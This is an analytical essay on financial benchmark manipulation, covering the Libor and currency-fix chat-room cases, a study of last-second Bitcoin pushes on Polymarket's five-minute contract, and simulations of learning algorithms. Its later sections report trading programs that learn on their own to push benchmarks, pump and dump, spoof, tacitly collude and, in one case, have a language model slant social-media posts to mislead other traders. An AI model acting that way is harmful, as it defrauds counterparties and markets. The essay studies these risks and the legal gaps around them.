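Deutsche's desks checked for conflicts within the bank too. In 2006 a manager in Frankfurt asked a colleague in London whether both wanted a low euro rate, since it made no sense to push in opposite directions. At UBS, a trader who submitted euro rates asked colleagues which way they wanted them. In the CFTC's extracts, he explains that he wanted to avoid arguments afterwards about why he had set a rate high or low.

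Traders with opposing positions did not always cooperate. In 2005 a Deutsche manager complained that another bank was deliberately pushing dollar Libor the wrong way because it had the opposite position. He urged his submitter to "take them on", and the submitter agreed to try. The exchange records Deutsche's side of the conflict, but it shows only what the manager believed about the other bank.

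### The London currency fix: one trader pushes for the group

The 4 pm fix depends on trading during a 60-second window around 4 pm London time. Clients often ask a bank to buy or sell currency for them at whatever rate the fix turns out to be. If clients want to sell pounds, the bank agrees to buy them at the fix and sells pounds in the market to cover itself. It profits if its average selling price is higher than the fix, so it gains from a low fix.

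Once the price has fallen back after her push, Ann has to get rid of the units she bought. The bank, however, sells pounds that its clients supply, so it has nothing to unwind unless it sells more than their orders require.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that traders at rival banks used private chat rooms to tell each other the size and direction of their clients' orders. According to the regulator's *Final Notice* (2014) on Citibank, a trader whose orders would have moved the rate the wrong way for the group looked for somebody outside it to take them before the fix. Traders with orders in the desired direction could hand them to one member, who traded for everybody. Members also made deals with outsiders, either to add to the group's orders or to remove orders that would have worked against it.

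In the notice's main example, Citibank wanted to raise the euro's dollar price at another benchmark, the European Central Bank's 1:15 pm fix. Its clients' orders required it to buy €83 million. Two banks in the chat had orders to sell €47 million and €39 million, which they disposed of elsewhere. Two others transferred to Citibank their orders to buy €26 million and €49 million. Through similar trades with other parties, Citibank raised the total it planned to buy to €542 million.

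In the last 15 seconds before the fix, Citibank placed four buy orders of increasing size, each priced above the best available offer. Its purchases made up 73% of all euro buying on the trading platform over about half a minute. The first trade at 1:15 was at the price of Citibank's last order, the central bank published the same rate, and Citibank made $99,000.

Handing the orders to one trader removed much of the free-riding problem, because Citibank could decide on all the buying without having to trust four other banks to buy their share. A bank that transferred its orders gave up its own chance of profiting from the price move, but it could expect similar help in future. The regulator describes these groups as based on mutual benefit.

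The banks in the FCA's *Final Notice* on HSBC did more of their trading separately. HSBC told another bank that it had client orders to sell £400 million at the 4 pm fix, and three other banks in its chats also had orders to sell. Eighteen minutes before the fix, one of the three warned HSBC that an outsider was preparing to buy. That bank then matched part of its own order with the outsider's to keep that buying out of the fix, leaving itself £90 million to sell.

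HSBC sold £381 million between 3:32 and 4:01, about 18% of it before the window opened. The four banks accounted for 63% of selling during the window. The pound fell from $1.6044 to $1.6009 before the window opened, and the fix was $1.6003. HSBC made about $162,000, or roughly four hundredths of a cent per pound sold. HSBC had real client orders to sell, which might have lowered the rate even without coordination. The regulator calls the episode an attempt to manipulate the fix.

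Both groups had to keep their plans from traders who might exploit them. One Citibank trader discussing a possible new member did not want others in the market to know what the group shared, and asked whether the newcomer would protect the group as its members protected each other. In the CFTC's *Examples of Misconduct in Private Chat Rooms* (2015), traders debated whether they could admit a man from Barclays and still share as much information and risk as before. An HSBC trader complained that another member had not told him about a large order before a fix. These exchanges show how members chose and policed their partners, although a complaint is much weaker than the permanent punishment in Ann and Beth's game.

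### The penalties

The FCA announced fines totalling £1.1 billion on five banks, including £216.4 million for HSBC and £225.6 million for Citibank, for failing to control their currency traders. The CFTC (2014) imposed penalties of more than $1.4 billion on the same five banks for attempting to manipulate currency benchmarks and for helping other banks to do so. Barclays settled later and paid the U.S. regulator another $400 million. The CFTC (2015) said this amount partly reflected the delay.

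The CFTC imposed penalties of $700 million on UBS and $800 million on Deutsche Bank in cases over interest-rate benchmarks. The CFTC (2015) said Deutsche Bank's conduct included helping traders at other banks. By 2016, the CFTC (2016) had imposed more than $5.08 billion in penalties in 17 benchmark cases, with over $1.8 billion for currency benchmarks and over $3.21 billion for interest-rate benchmarks.

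These penalties are much larger than the profits of $99,000 and $162,000 in the two currency examples, but they cover years of conduct, while each example covers one fix on one day. The Citibank and HSBC findings also rest heavily on the traders' chat messages to one another. Without those messages, the banks' client orders would have given them an innocent explanation for much of the same trading.

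## What happened to Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract?

Polymarket launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on 12 February 2026, and traders began placing large Bitcoin orders on the Binance exchange just before each contract settled. Dai and colleagues conclude that contract holders were pushing Bitcoin's price. They have strong evidence that late trades decided outcomes, and weaker evidence about who made those trades and why.

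An "Up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute round is at or above its price at the start, called the strike. A "Down" contract pays $1 otherwise. A new round begins every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, both prices were single readings from the Chainlink oracle, so Bitcoin's price at one instant decided the outcome.

In the median round, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Bitcoin typically moved by 0.066% over the five minutes, so a small push at the end could change the result. Binance's price usually sat about 0.025% above the oracle's, so a trader who wanted an "Up" result had to push Binance's price past the strike by more than that gap.

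### Why ordinary buyers lose in the model

In Dai and colleagues' model, a trader first buys a contract. Two orders for the asset then arrive, one early and one just before the close. The contract buyer may be a manipulator or an ordinary buyer with no information. If she is a manipulator, only she can trade just before the close.

The paper illustrates the model with one set of numbers, and the amounts below follow from its formulas. The asset will be worth either $1 more or $1 less than the strike, and 30% of ordinary orders come from a trader who knows which. After an early sale, the dealer lowers the price by 30 cents because the seller might be that trader. If the late order is a purchase, it is equally strong evidence in the other direction, so the price returns to the strike and an Up contract has an even chance of paying.

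If the contract's buyer might be a manipulator, the dealer gives less weight to the late purchase because it may be an attempt to push the price up, and the price ends 2.6 cents below the strike. With the small random error that the model adds to the settlement price, the contract pays 37% of the time instead of 50%.

An ordinary buyer encounters an early sale followed by a late purchase a little less than a quarter of the time. Overall, she pays 50 cents for a contract worth 47 cents. She loses those 3 cents even in rounds without a manipulator, because the dealer can't rule one out.

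The manipulator can make the late purchase herself instead of waiting for someone else to do it. After an early sale, she overpays for the asset by 27 cents in exchange for a 37% chance of collecting $1. After an early purchase, she does nothing, because her contract will pay anyway. Her average profit is about 5 cents per contract.

In the model, the manipulator earns the most by taking part in about 4% of rounds. If she took part in 8%, dealers would discount late purchases so heavily that a push would earn her no more than it cost. This restraint works only because the model has a single manipulator whose habits the dealers can observe. Several independent manipulators would probably push too often for their own good, since each would bear only part of the losses that an extra push causes the group.

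### The last ten seconds

Polymarket launched its contracts on different dates, which made a before-and-after comparison possible. The fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract began trading on 9 October 2025, and the four-hour contract followed six days later. Dai and colleagues took Binance data from July 2025 to 8 April 2026, divided every five-minute interval into ten-second pieces, and compared the last piece with the earlier ones. They measured order flow as the absolute difference between buying and selling.

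Before any of these contracts existed, the last ten seconds of each five-minute interval looked like the rest. Once the five-minute contract was trading, order flow in those seconds rose 50% relative to the rest of the interval, and price moves were 15% larger. About a tenth of the late price move reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch.

Many things changed in crypto markets over those months, so the timing alone doesn't prove much. Polymarket's odds provide a better test. In about 6% of rounds, the Up contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the outcome. Late order flow, relative to earlier in the round, was about 3.9 times as large in these near-even rounds as in the others. About a quarter of the late price move reversed. A general change in how people trade Bitcoin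 at five-minute marks would not make late order flow depend on Polymarket's odds.

Dealers' behavior also fits the model. At the close of near-even rounds, dealers on Binance offered to buy or sell about 19% more Bitcoin near the current price, consistent with their treating late orders as uninformed. On Polymarket, where a dealer might be selling a contract to someone about to push the Bitcoin price, the corresponding amount was 64% lower.

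However, three quarters of the price move in near-even rounds did not reverse within ten seconds. Some late traders may have had information, or the effects of the pushes may have lasted longer.

### Overturned outcomes

The researchers looked for likely pushes by dividing each round's order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical ten-second flow earlier in the round. They labeled the top tenth of rounds by this ratio, 1,613 out of 16,073, as manipulated. In these suspect rounds, order flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in a typical earlier ten seconds. The suspect rounds were especially common at weekends and between 21:00 and 07:00 UTC, when the market is thin.

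The side that the late trading supported won far more often than usual. The table shows how often the less likely side, the underdog, won.

| Favorite's chance of winning, ten seconds before the close | Underdog won, ordinary rounds | Underdog won, suspect rounds with late trading in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
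| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

The bottom row covers 304 suspect rounds, so about a hundred outcomes that the market had treated as nearly certain went the other way.

These figures show that large late trades changed outcomes, but a large trade moves the price whatever its motive. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that large flows also accompany news.

The direction of the trades is another reason for caution. In another 300 suspect rounds where the favorite's chance was at least 90%, the late trading supported the favorite. The model's manipulator would never make such a trade, because her contract would pay without it. If many of these trades had nothing to do with Polymarket, one would expect an even split between the two sides.

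However, 33% of near-even rounds were suspect, compared with 9% of the rest, and unrelated trades would not cluster in near-even rounds. The suspect group probably contains both pushes and ordinary large trades.

### Who made the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each wallet's profit. They labeled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspect rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. Of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in suspect rounds and about $90,000 in all other rounds.

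Retail traders, meaning everyone who was neither a labeled manipulator nor a market maker, lost $7.6 million in suspect rounds. That was $4,715 a round, compared with $221 in ordinary rounds. Market makers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

The $8.2 million leaves out Polymarket's fees and anything the manipulators lost on Binance, so it is not a net profit from manipulation. A 0.3% loss on a $1.7 million Bitcoin trade would be $5,100, enough to wipe out the $5,096 that the labeled wallets made in an average suspect round.

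The total also depends on the cutoffs for minimum profit and number of rounds, and ranges from $4.1 million to $10 million. *Şok eden araştırma*, a Turkish news report from July, put the transfer at about $1.28 million. The report gave the wrong launch date for the contract, so its lower figure may also be a mistake.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the wallets by their profits in the suspect rounds. If they had picked a tenth of all rounds at random and listed the wallets that made the most money in them, those wallets would also show large profits in those rounds and no particular advantage elsewhere, even if nobody had manipulated anything. The contrast between $8.2 million and $90,000 therefore proves little by itself. A better test would choose the wallets using half of the suspect rounds and measure their profits in the other half, but the paper reports no such test.

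A later result gives a rough idea of how much profit the selection alone can produce. The researchers applied the same selection rule to the 79 days after Polymarket changed its settlement rule, when they found little sign of manipulation. It still picked out 184 wallets, with $1.1 million of profit in the rounds with the largest flows, compared with 921 wallets and $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. Trading volume per round was more than a third lower after the change, but that explains only part of the difference. The comparison is loose because the researchers also measured large flows differently after the change, but it suggests that most of the earlier profit did not come from selection.

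The market makers' results are less open to this objection, because the researchers identified them mainly by how they traded. The market makers quoted prices frequently and ended most rounds with little money at stake. As a group, they made $3.1 million in ordinary rounds but lost money in suspect ones.

The paper does not show that the labeled wallets were automated, used AI or acted together. The Binance data give the price, size and direction of each trade but do not identify the trader, so the researchers could not match any wallet to a push. Some of the 821 wallets may have held the winning side when somebody else pushed. One person may also control many wallets.

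The 921 wallets from the later period averaged about 20 rounds a day each, which a person could manage. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues describe the Binance trades as coordinated with the labeled wallets' positions. Their evidence is that the wallets built up positions during the round on the side that the late Bitcoin trades then favored. But the researchers had selected wallets that won in such rounds, so the wallets' positions would tend to match the late trades anyway.

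### Could dealers have been hedging?

The main innocent explanation is hedging. Polymarket dealers who had sold Up contracts may have bought Bitcoin to offset their risk and unintentionally pushed its price above the strike.

Dai and colleagues give three reasons to reject this explanation. First, a contract that is almost certain to win barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so market makers had little to hedge in the rounds where late trading overturned a near-certain result. Second, the buying seems to come too late to be hedging. In rounds with an upward push, market makers steadily built up a position of about 1,350 Up contracts sold, but net buying on Binance stayed near zero for the first 215 seconds. Third, the market makers could lose at most about $1,400 on those contracts, which hardly seems to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

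The size of the trade doesn't rule out a hedge. In a near-even round with ten seconds left, a price move of about 0.02%, which is normal for ten seconds, can decide the contract. To offset a 50-cent loss with a move that small, a dealer needs $2,500 of Bitcoin per contract, so hedging 1,350 contracts would take more than $3 million. She would need much less earlier in the round, so some of the hedging would naturally come late. However, fees could easily make such a hedge not worth the trouble.

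The argument about near-certain contracts depends on how certain they were. If price changes follow a normal distribution, a contract with a 90% chance of winning is almost half as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as one with a 50% chance. At 99%, it is only about 7% as sensitive. Hedging could therefore explain some reversals near 90% but is a poor explanation for those at 99%, and the paper groups the two together.

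### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A longer contract gives a manipulator fewer chances to decide the outcome, because more orders arrive before the close and they usually move the price well away from the strike. In the model, with the same numbers as before, a push can change the result half of the time when one ordinary order precedes it. With eleven ordinary orders, it can do so only 14% of the time, and the manipulator's expected profit falls in the same proportion.

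Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract provides a test. It settled on the same kind of oracle reading and was the most heavily traded of these contracts before the five-minute launch. It ends at every third five-minute mark. Dai and colleagues measured the change in late trading at those marks after the October launch and subtracted the change at the other five-minute marks.

The fifteen-minute contract raised late order flow by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The researchers detected no effect on price moves and no extra reversal. Late order flow was about 27% higher when the fifteen-minute contract was near even than when it was not, again without extra reversal, but only 229 rounds were near even.

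A result in the paper's appendix, however, suggests that traders began to push the fifteen-minute contract too after the five-minute contract launched, perhaps after learning on the shorter one. In some rounds, the fifteen-minute contract was near even at the end while the five-minute contract was already close to decided. Late order flow in those rounds was about three times as large as when neither contract was near even, and the price reversed more, though there were only 132 such rounds. A fifteen-minute horizon may make profitable pushes rarer without eliminating them.

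### The switch to an averaged price

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July. On 30 July, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on a time-weighted average price. The five-minute contract moved to a 30-second average on 7 August and a 60-second average a week later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the study prompted the change. According to MGR Online's *กลุ่มทุนลึกลับป่วน Polymarket ปั่นราคาบิทคอยน์ ฟันกำไร 8.2 ล้านดอลลาร์ ก่อนดีลระดมทุน 2 หมื่นล้าน*, Polymarket's rival Kalshi had used a 60-second average from the start.

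With a 60-second average, a push confined to the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The researchers compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Compared with the period before any of the contracts existed, late order flow was 30% higher before the switch and 13% higher after it. Before the switch, late order flow was about 3.3 times as high in near-even rounds as in other rounds. Afterwards, the researchers could not detect a difference.

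Late trades also stopped deciding outcomes. Before the switch, when the favorite's chance was at least 90% and the late trading went against it, the underdog won 27% of the time, compared with under 1% in ordinary rounds. After the switch, the figures were 2.5% and 2%. (The researchers now measured the odds 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins.)

Of the 921 wallets the researchers had labeled manipulators before the switch, 323 kept trading. These made $8,000 in total in suspect rounds, compared with $7.4 million for the whole group before the switch. This is the weakest evidence for the new rule, because wallets chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse anyway. The Binance measures and the overturned outcomes also changed sharply, and they don't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

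Manipulators could have responded by spreading their pushes over the full minute. Some order flow moved to earlier in the minute, but it was not concentrated in near-even rounds. The 184 wallets that profited most in rounds with heavy trading over the full minute won about as often in other rounds.

Averaging may not be the only reason manipulators stopped. Publicity may also have contributed, and Polymarket changed its fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts on the same day, so none of the three kept the old rule for comparison. The switch also doesn't settle the question of hedging, because dealers have much less reason to hedge ten seconds before the close when five sixths of the average is already fixed.

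In March 2026, staff at the CFTC, a U.S. regulator, had already reaffirmed that event contracts must not be readily susceptible to manipulation. On 17 July, two days after Bloomberg's report, the securities regulator, the SEC, approved the exchange Cboe's plan to offer binary options on more stock indexes. These options run for at least a day, much longer than Polymarket's five-minute contract.

### Why older studies found manipulation less harmful

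Earlier research suggested that prediction markets could withstand manipulation. Dai and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which a manipulator can make a market's price more accurate, because her trades give informed traders more to gain. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found in 2008 that attempts to manipulate real political markets moved prices only briefly.

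In a less encouraging 2025 field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved the prices in 817 prediction markets. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still detectable.

All four studies concern the price of the contract itself, rather than the price used to settle a contract. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning an election, and a manipulator buys contracts until they cost 60 cents. Her trades don't change any votes, so anyone who knows the true odds can sell her a contract worth 40 cents for 60, for an expected profit of 20 cents. That profit attracts traders who correct the price.

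Suppose she bids a Bitcoin contract up from 40 cents to 60 and then pushes Bitcoin over the strike. Her contract pays $1, and the traders who sold it to her lose 40 cents each, even if 40% was an accurate estimate of its chances without the push. To protect themselves, they would have to sell enough Bitcoin to bring its price back below the strike within a few seconds. Selling Bitcoin after the close can still correct its price, but by then the contract has settled.

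## Do trading algorithms learn to push a benchmark without being told to?

The Binance data can't show whether the late Bitcoin orders came from people, from bots programmed to push the price, or from software that had learned to do so on its own. Researchers have studied the last possibility in simulated markets, where they know what each trader was instructed to do. In these simulations, a learner that holds contracts on a benchmark can learn to move the benchmark for profit. But the experiments put only one such learner in a market at a time and leave out most of what might stop it.

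### The Michigan experiments

The question goes back to *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019), a University of Michigan paper that simulated a market in a single security with an order book, which is a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Ten background traders and one manipulator each enter the market at random moments, about 50 times in a run. On each visit, the simulation gives the trader a rough estimate of the security's value, which averages 100,000, and randomly assigns it to buy or sell one unit. A background trader then names a price that would earn it a random profit of up to 1,000. If an existing offer gives it enough of that profit, it accepts the offer.

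The benchmark is the average price of all trades in the run. The background traders have no stake in it, but the manipulator has outside holdings equivalent to 40 bought or sold contracts that pay the benchmark. Its total profit is its market profit plus the value of those holdings. It can never own more than 10 units of the security, so its outside position is four times the largest position it can build in the market.

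The manipulator in this first study follows a hand-written strategy. To raise the benchmark, it adds a fixed amount to every price it would otherwise quote, and to lower the benchmark, it subtracts the same amount. When it adds 2,500, it bids 1,500 to 2,500 above its estimate of a unit's value and asks at least 2,500 above that estimate when selling, so it buys readily and seldom sells.

Shearer and colleagues gave the manipulator five amounts to choose from, including zero, which would have left the benchmark alone. They gave the background traders five levels of willingness to accept existing offers. To look for a Nash equilibrium, they simulated combinations of these strategies at least 50,000 times each. Every market they tried had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500 and would have earned less by choosing zero.

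The manipulator lost money on its trades but more than recovered it on its outside holdings. The background traders gained because the manipulator gave them better prices, so they had no reason to avoid it. Whoever held the opposite side of those outside contracts paid for both gains. The market also worked less well, because the manipulator bought units that other traders valued more.

Shearer and colleagues' argument doesn't establish their further claim that the manipulator gains more than the background traders do. If a push earns the manipulator 100 on the contracts and costs it 60 in the market, it keeps 40, and the background traders could gain more than that.

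The hand-written strategy ignores the state of the market, which the researchers named as a limitation. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies that a neural network learned through reinforcement learning, while the background traders kept their simple rules. The pattern of gains and losses was the same as before.

A trading algorithm can learn to push a benchmark without being told to, but only if its reward includes profit on contracts that settle against the benchmark and it can trade in the market that sets it. If it were rewarded only for its profits in that market, it would have no reason to accept losing trades there. Firms that want a program to manage the contracts and the underlying together have an ordinary reason to reward it for the combined profit, because that reward would also teach it to hedge.

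The background traders are much easier to exploit than real dealers. They don't account for why somebody is buying, whereas the dealers in Kumar and Seppi's model allow for the possibility that a buyer is pushing the benchmark. The simulation also leaves out the holders of the opposite contracts, so they can't push the benchmark the other way. The manipulator receives its contracts at the start, so it never has to buy them from someone who might suspect its purpose.

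### Learning to move a price for its own sake

Two studies from July 2026 examine a harder task. Their agents hold no contracts, so moving the price has to pay for itself.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave a reinforcement-learning trader 21 steps to buy and sell one asset, ending with none. In their model, a trader can profit from a pump and dump, raising the price cheaply with many tiny purchases and then selling everything at the end. This works because small trades have a disproportionate effect on the price. Buying a twentieth of a unit moves the price 74% as far as buying a whole unit, while the temporary cost of trading grows with the square of the amount.

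The learner had 500 practice runs and observed only the time, the price and its own holdings. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the formula's parameters from past orders. They tested both on 1,000 new runs, and the table shows the average profit per run.

| Volatility | Learner, 500 practice runs | Estimated formula, 500 orders | Estimated formula, 5,000 orders |
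|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0020) | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| Medium (0.0030) | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| High (0.0168) | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

With equal amounts of data, the learner did better at every level of volatility, because errors in the estimated parameters caused the conventional method to make costly trades. With ten times the data, the conventional method did better when volatility was low. Its small profit at medium volatility is probably luck. The researchers repeated that test 100 times and found a statistically significant result in five, about as many as chance would produce.

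At high volatility, neither the learner's profit nor that of the best scheme computed with full knowledge of the market was large enough to distinguish from luck. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that high volatility prevents traders from exploiting manipulation, but their results don't show this. In their model, random price moves cancel out on average, so a given scheme has the same expected profit at any volatility. At all three volatility levels, the standard deviation of the learner's profits was about 2.6 times the volatility, which suggests that the learner was running nearly the same scheme each time.

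If the true average profit were 0.0005 at high volatility too, detecting it reliably would take about 30,000 test runs. Such noise makes manipulation risky and hard to prove, but a program that runs constantly could still profit from manipulation.

The learner also worked out less on its own than the results suggest, because the design of the experiment determined the order of its trades. Its reward at each step counted the value of what it bought as a gain, although a purchase costs money, and the rules then forced it to sell everything in the last step. When the researchers reversed the sign of that value in the reward, it learned to sell first and buy back at the end.

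The learner did have to discover how little to trade. According to the paper's formula, 20 equal purchases followed by one sale are profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units, far below the limit of 15. The spread of its profits implies that it bought about 0.05 units at a time.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large investor among 20,000 small ones who tended to buy after the price had risen. The large investor was a small neural network trained by evolutionary search, which tried 40 versions, shifted the next 40 towards those with the highest returns, and repeated this 800 times.

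The trained network bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold over the next 130 and waited for 28 before starting again. It earned 37.7% on average over 2,000 simulated trading days, whereas a buy-and-hold strategy lost 33.4%.

The researchers had given the network one manipulative tool, wash trading, which means buying and selling at the same time. In their model, this raised the price. When they removed this effect, the trained network still went through its cycles and earned slightly more. The training had also included a bonus for completing cycles, but a network retrained without the bonus completed about as many.

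In this model, price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded, so a trade four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The claim that manipulation cycles need square-root impact rests on simplified equations that replace the network with a smooth rule. When impact is proportional to the amount traded, these equations no longer produce self-sustaining cycles.

Manipulation may still be profitable, since Zhou and colleagues found that networks with too little capital to sustain a cycle could still trade profitably. Their paper also contradicts itself. The abstract says that proportional impact makes the market of small investors stable in all conditions, but the main text says that it easily makes that market unstable.

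For a trader who holds contracts, the shape of price impact matters less. In the earlier one-trader example, the trader with 100 contracts earned the most by buying 50 units when impact was proportional. With square-root impact, she would buy 33 and still make a profit.

Neither study includes an order book, a rival large trader or a benchmark. Both show that a search for profit can lead to price manipulation in a market built to allow it. It is much less clear whether the same search would succeed in a real market, because failed experiments there cost money and other traders adapt.

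Trading algorithms have also learned other kinds of manipulation. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a trading agent that controlled a language model, which wrote social media posts for other simulated traders to read. The agent learned to slant the posts in ways that increased its profit. Byrd had earlier reported a reinforcement-learning trader that stumbled on spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others and cancelling them before they fill.

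### Several learners with contracts

No published experiment appears to have put two or more learning algorithms with benchmark positions in the same market. This is the case that matters most for contracts like Polymarket's, which many traders hold at once.

The results for one learner don't show what several would do. Ann and Beth, the two traders in the earlier example, raise the price by 67 cents if they act separately and by a dollar if they act jointly. Two learners in their place might reach either result, or do worse than both, because each would be learning while the other's pushes kept changing the price. To test for collusion, an experiment would have to compare the size of their push with the 67 cents, then force one learner to buy less and see whether the other retaliated. Researchers have run tests of that kind on learners that set prices and on learners that trade without a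 benchmark position.

### Can a program intend to manipulate?

Suppose a firm gives a learning algorithm contracts, an account to trade the underlying asset and a reward for total profit, and the algorithm starts to push the settlement price. In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman raise the problem that U.S. manipulation law generally requires intent, which a program that merely maximizes profit may lack. If nobody at the firm foresaw the pushes, the firm may have lacked intent too.

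Under the traditional test in U.S. futures law, a trader has manipulated a price if she was able to influence it, the price was artificial, she caused the artificial price, and she specifically intended to cause it.

In 2018 the CFTC lost a case under this test against the trading firm DRW. DRW held a thinly traded interest-rate contract that gained value when its price rose, and had placed bids for it during the window that set its settlement price. But the judge accepted that DRW believed the contract was worth more than the market price, and ruled that wanting to affect a price is different from wanting to make it artificial.

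Congress widened the law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under a rule that the CFTC adopted the following year, recklessness is enough for some kinds of manipulation. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, approve of the lower standards of proof but warn that rules this broad invite abuse. They want courts to rely more on economic evidence, including statistical screens for signs of manipulation in trading data.

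The recklessness rule may still not cover pushing a benchmark. A federal court ruled in 2015 that it covers only fraud, and someone who only buys the asset in the open market has not lied. Another provision of the 2010 act bans intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period. That provision fits a last-minute push well, but it applies only to trading on exchanges and platforms registered with the CFTC, so it would not obviously apply to a Bitcoin purchase on Binance.

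Stock-market law is no clearer. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018) reports that federal appeals courts disagree about whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

A firm that notices the pushes and keeps the program running has made a choice of its own, which narrows the gap. A firm that never looked is the difficult case, because recklessness usually requires a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known of it. That would be hard to prove against the first firm whose learner pushed a benchmark, but it should become easier as more research shows that learners can manipulate prices.

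A regulator could close the gap by banning any trade that is profitable only because it changes the settlement value, whoever or whatever made it. It could also require firms to test their learning algorithms before using them, or to keep a program that trades the underlying from using information about the firm's contracts or being rewarded for them. This separation removes the incentive to push the benchmark, but it also prevents the program from learning to hedge the contracts.

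The argument for keeping an intent test is that honest trades, such as a dealer's hedges, can look just like attempts to push the price. If a dealer risked a penalty whenever her hedge moved the settlement price, she might stop selling contracts or charge more for them. DRW's bids raised the settlement price, which benefited the firm, and a rule based only on effects could have punished the firm for trading on an honest opinion.

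Intent may be easier to investigate in a program than in a person. The cases against the currency dealers relied on their chat messages, which a learning algorithm would not leave behind. But investigators could run a copy of the program in a simulated market, once with its contracts and once without them. If it buys just before settlement only when it holds contracts that gain from a higher price, they have good evidence of what the purchases are for. They could also reverse its position to see whether its trades push the price against its contracts, as a hedge does, or in their favor.

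Such a test requires the firm to have kept the program as it was on the day and a record of what the program observed. The test also shows only why the program traded. Whether the firm is responsible would still depend on what its staff knew, unless the law no longer required proof of that.

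## Do learning algorithms come to trade as a cartel?

In simulations, learning algorithms that trade in the same market can earn more than they would if they competed. None of these algorithms held contracts on a benchmark, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether algorithms would push a settlement price. They do show whether separate programs can learn to cooperate without communicating, which they would have to do to push the price together tacitly.

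Much of this work goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Emilio Calvano and co-authors published in 2020. They simulated competing firms whose pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without being told to collude. The firms could observe one another's prices, whereas traders usually see only the market price, which also reflects everybody else's orders.

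### The Kyle market

Economists often study informed trading with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An informed trader knows what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of all their orders and sets a single price, which rises by λ for each unit of net buying. Kyle's model has one informed trader, but later versions have several who all face the same pricing rule, so each one's purchases raise the price for the others.

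The table shows average results when two informed traders know that the asset is worth $1 more than the market expects and λ is about 0.47.

| | Each buys | Price rise | Profit per unit | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 units | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 units | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.265 |

The cartel trades less because each unit one member buys raises the price the other pays. Its members earn 9/8 of what they would earn by competing, but each has a reason to cheat. If one member keeps to 0.53 units, the other earns the most by buying 0.80. The cheater then earns about 30 cents and the loyal member 20.

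Ann and Beth's profits are $50 from a joint push and $44.44 from separate pushes. The ratio is the same, 9/8, because both games have the structure of a Cournot duopoly. However, Ann and Beth collude by buying more of the underlying, while informed traders collude by buying less.

The ratio holds when λ stays the same. If the market maker set prices as in Kyle's original model, λ would adjust to the cartel's behavior, and the cartel would gain only about 6%.

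### How a Q-learner decides

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, one for each combination of situation and action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random, less often as training goes on. After each action, it adds the profit it received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this total. If α is 0.01, an old estimate of 50 and a total of 40 give a new estimate of 49.9. A large α makes the program learn quickly, but a few lucky or unlucky results can then mislead it.

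In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a repeated Kyle market with Q-learners. They also added investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below its average value. The market maker balances keeping the price close to the asset's true value against avoiding a large position of its own.

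In the main experiments, two learners trade a new short-lived asset each period. Each learner knows the asset's value and remembers the previous asset's value and price. It chooses one of 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly less than the cartel's order to slightly more than the competitive one. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run only when the learners' strategies had not changed for a million periods.

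On a scale where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is that of a perfect cartel, the learners averaged about 0.75 when there was very little noise trading. Their profits were then about 10% above the competitive level.

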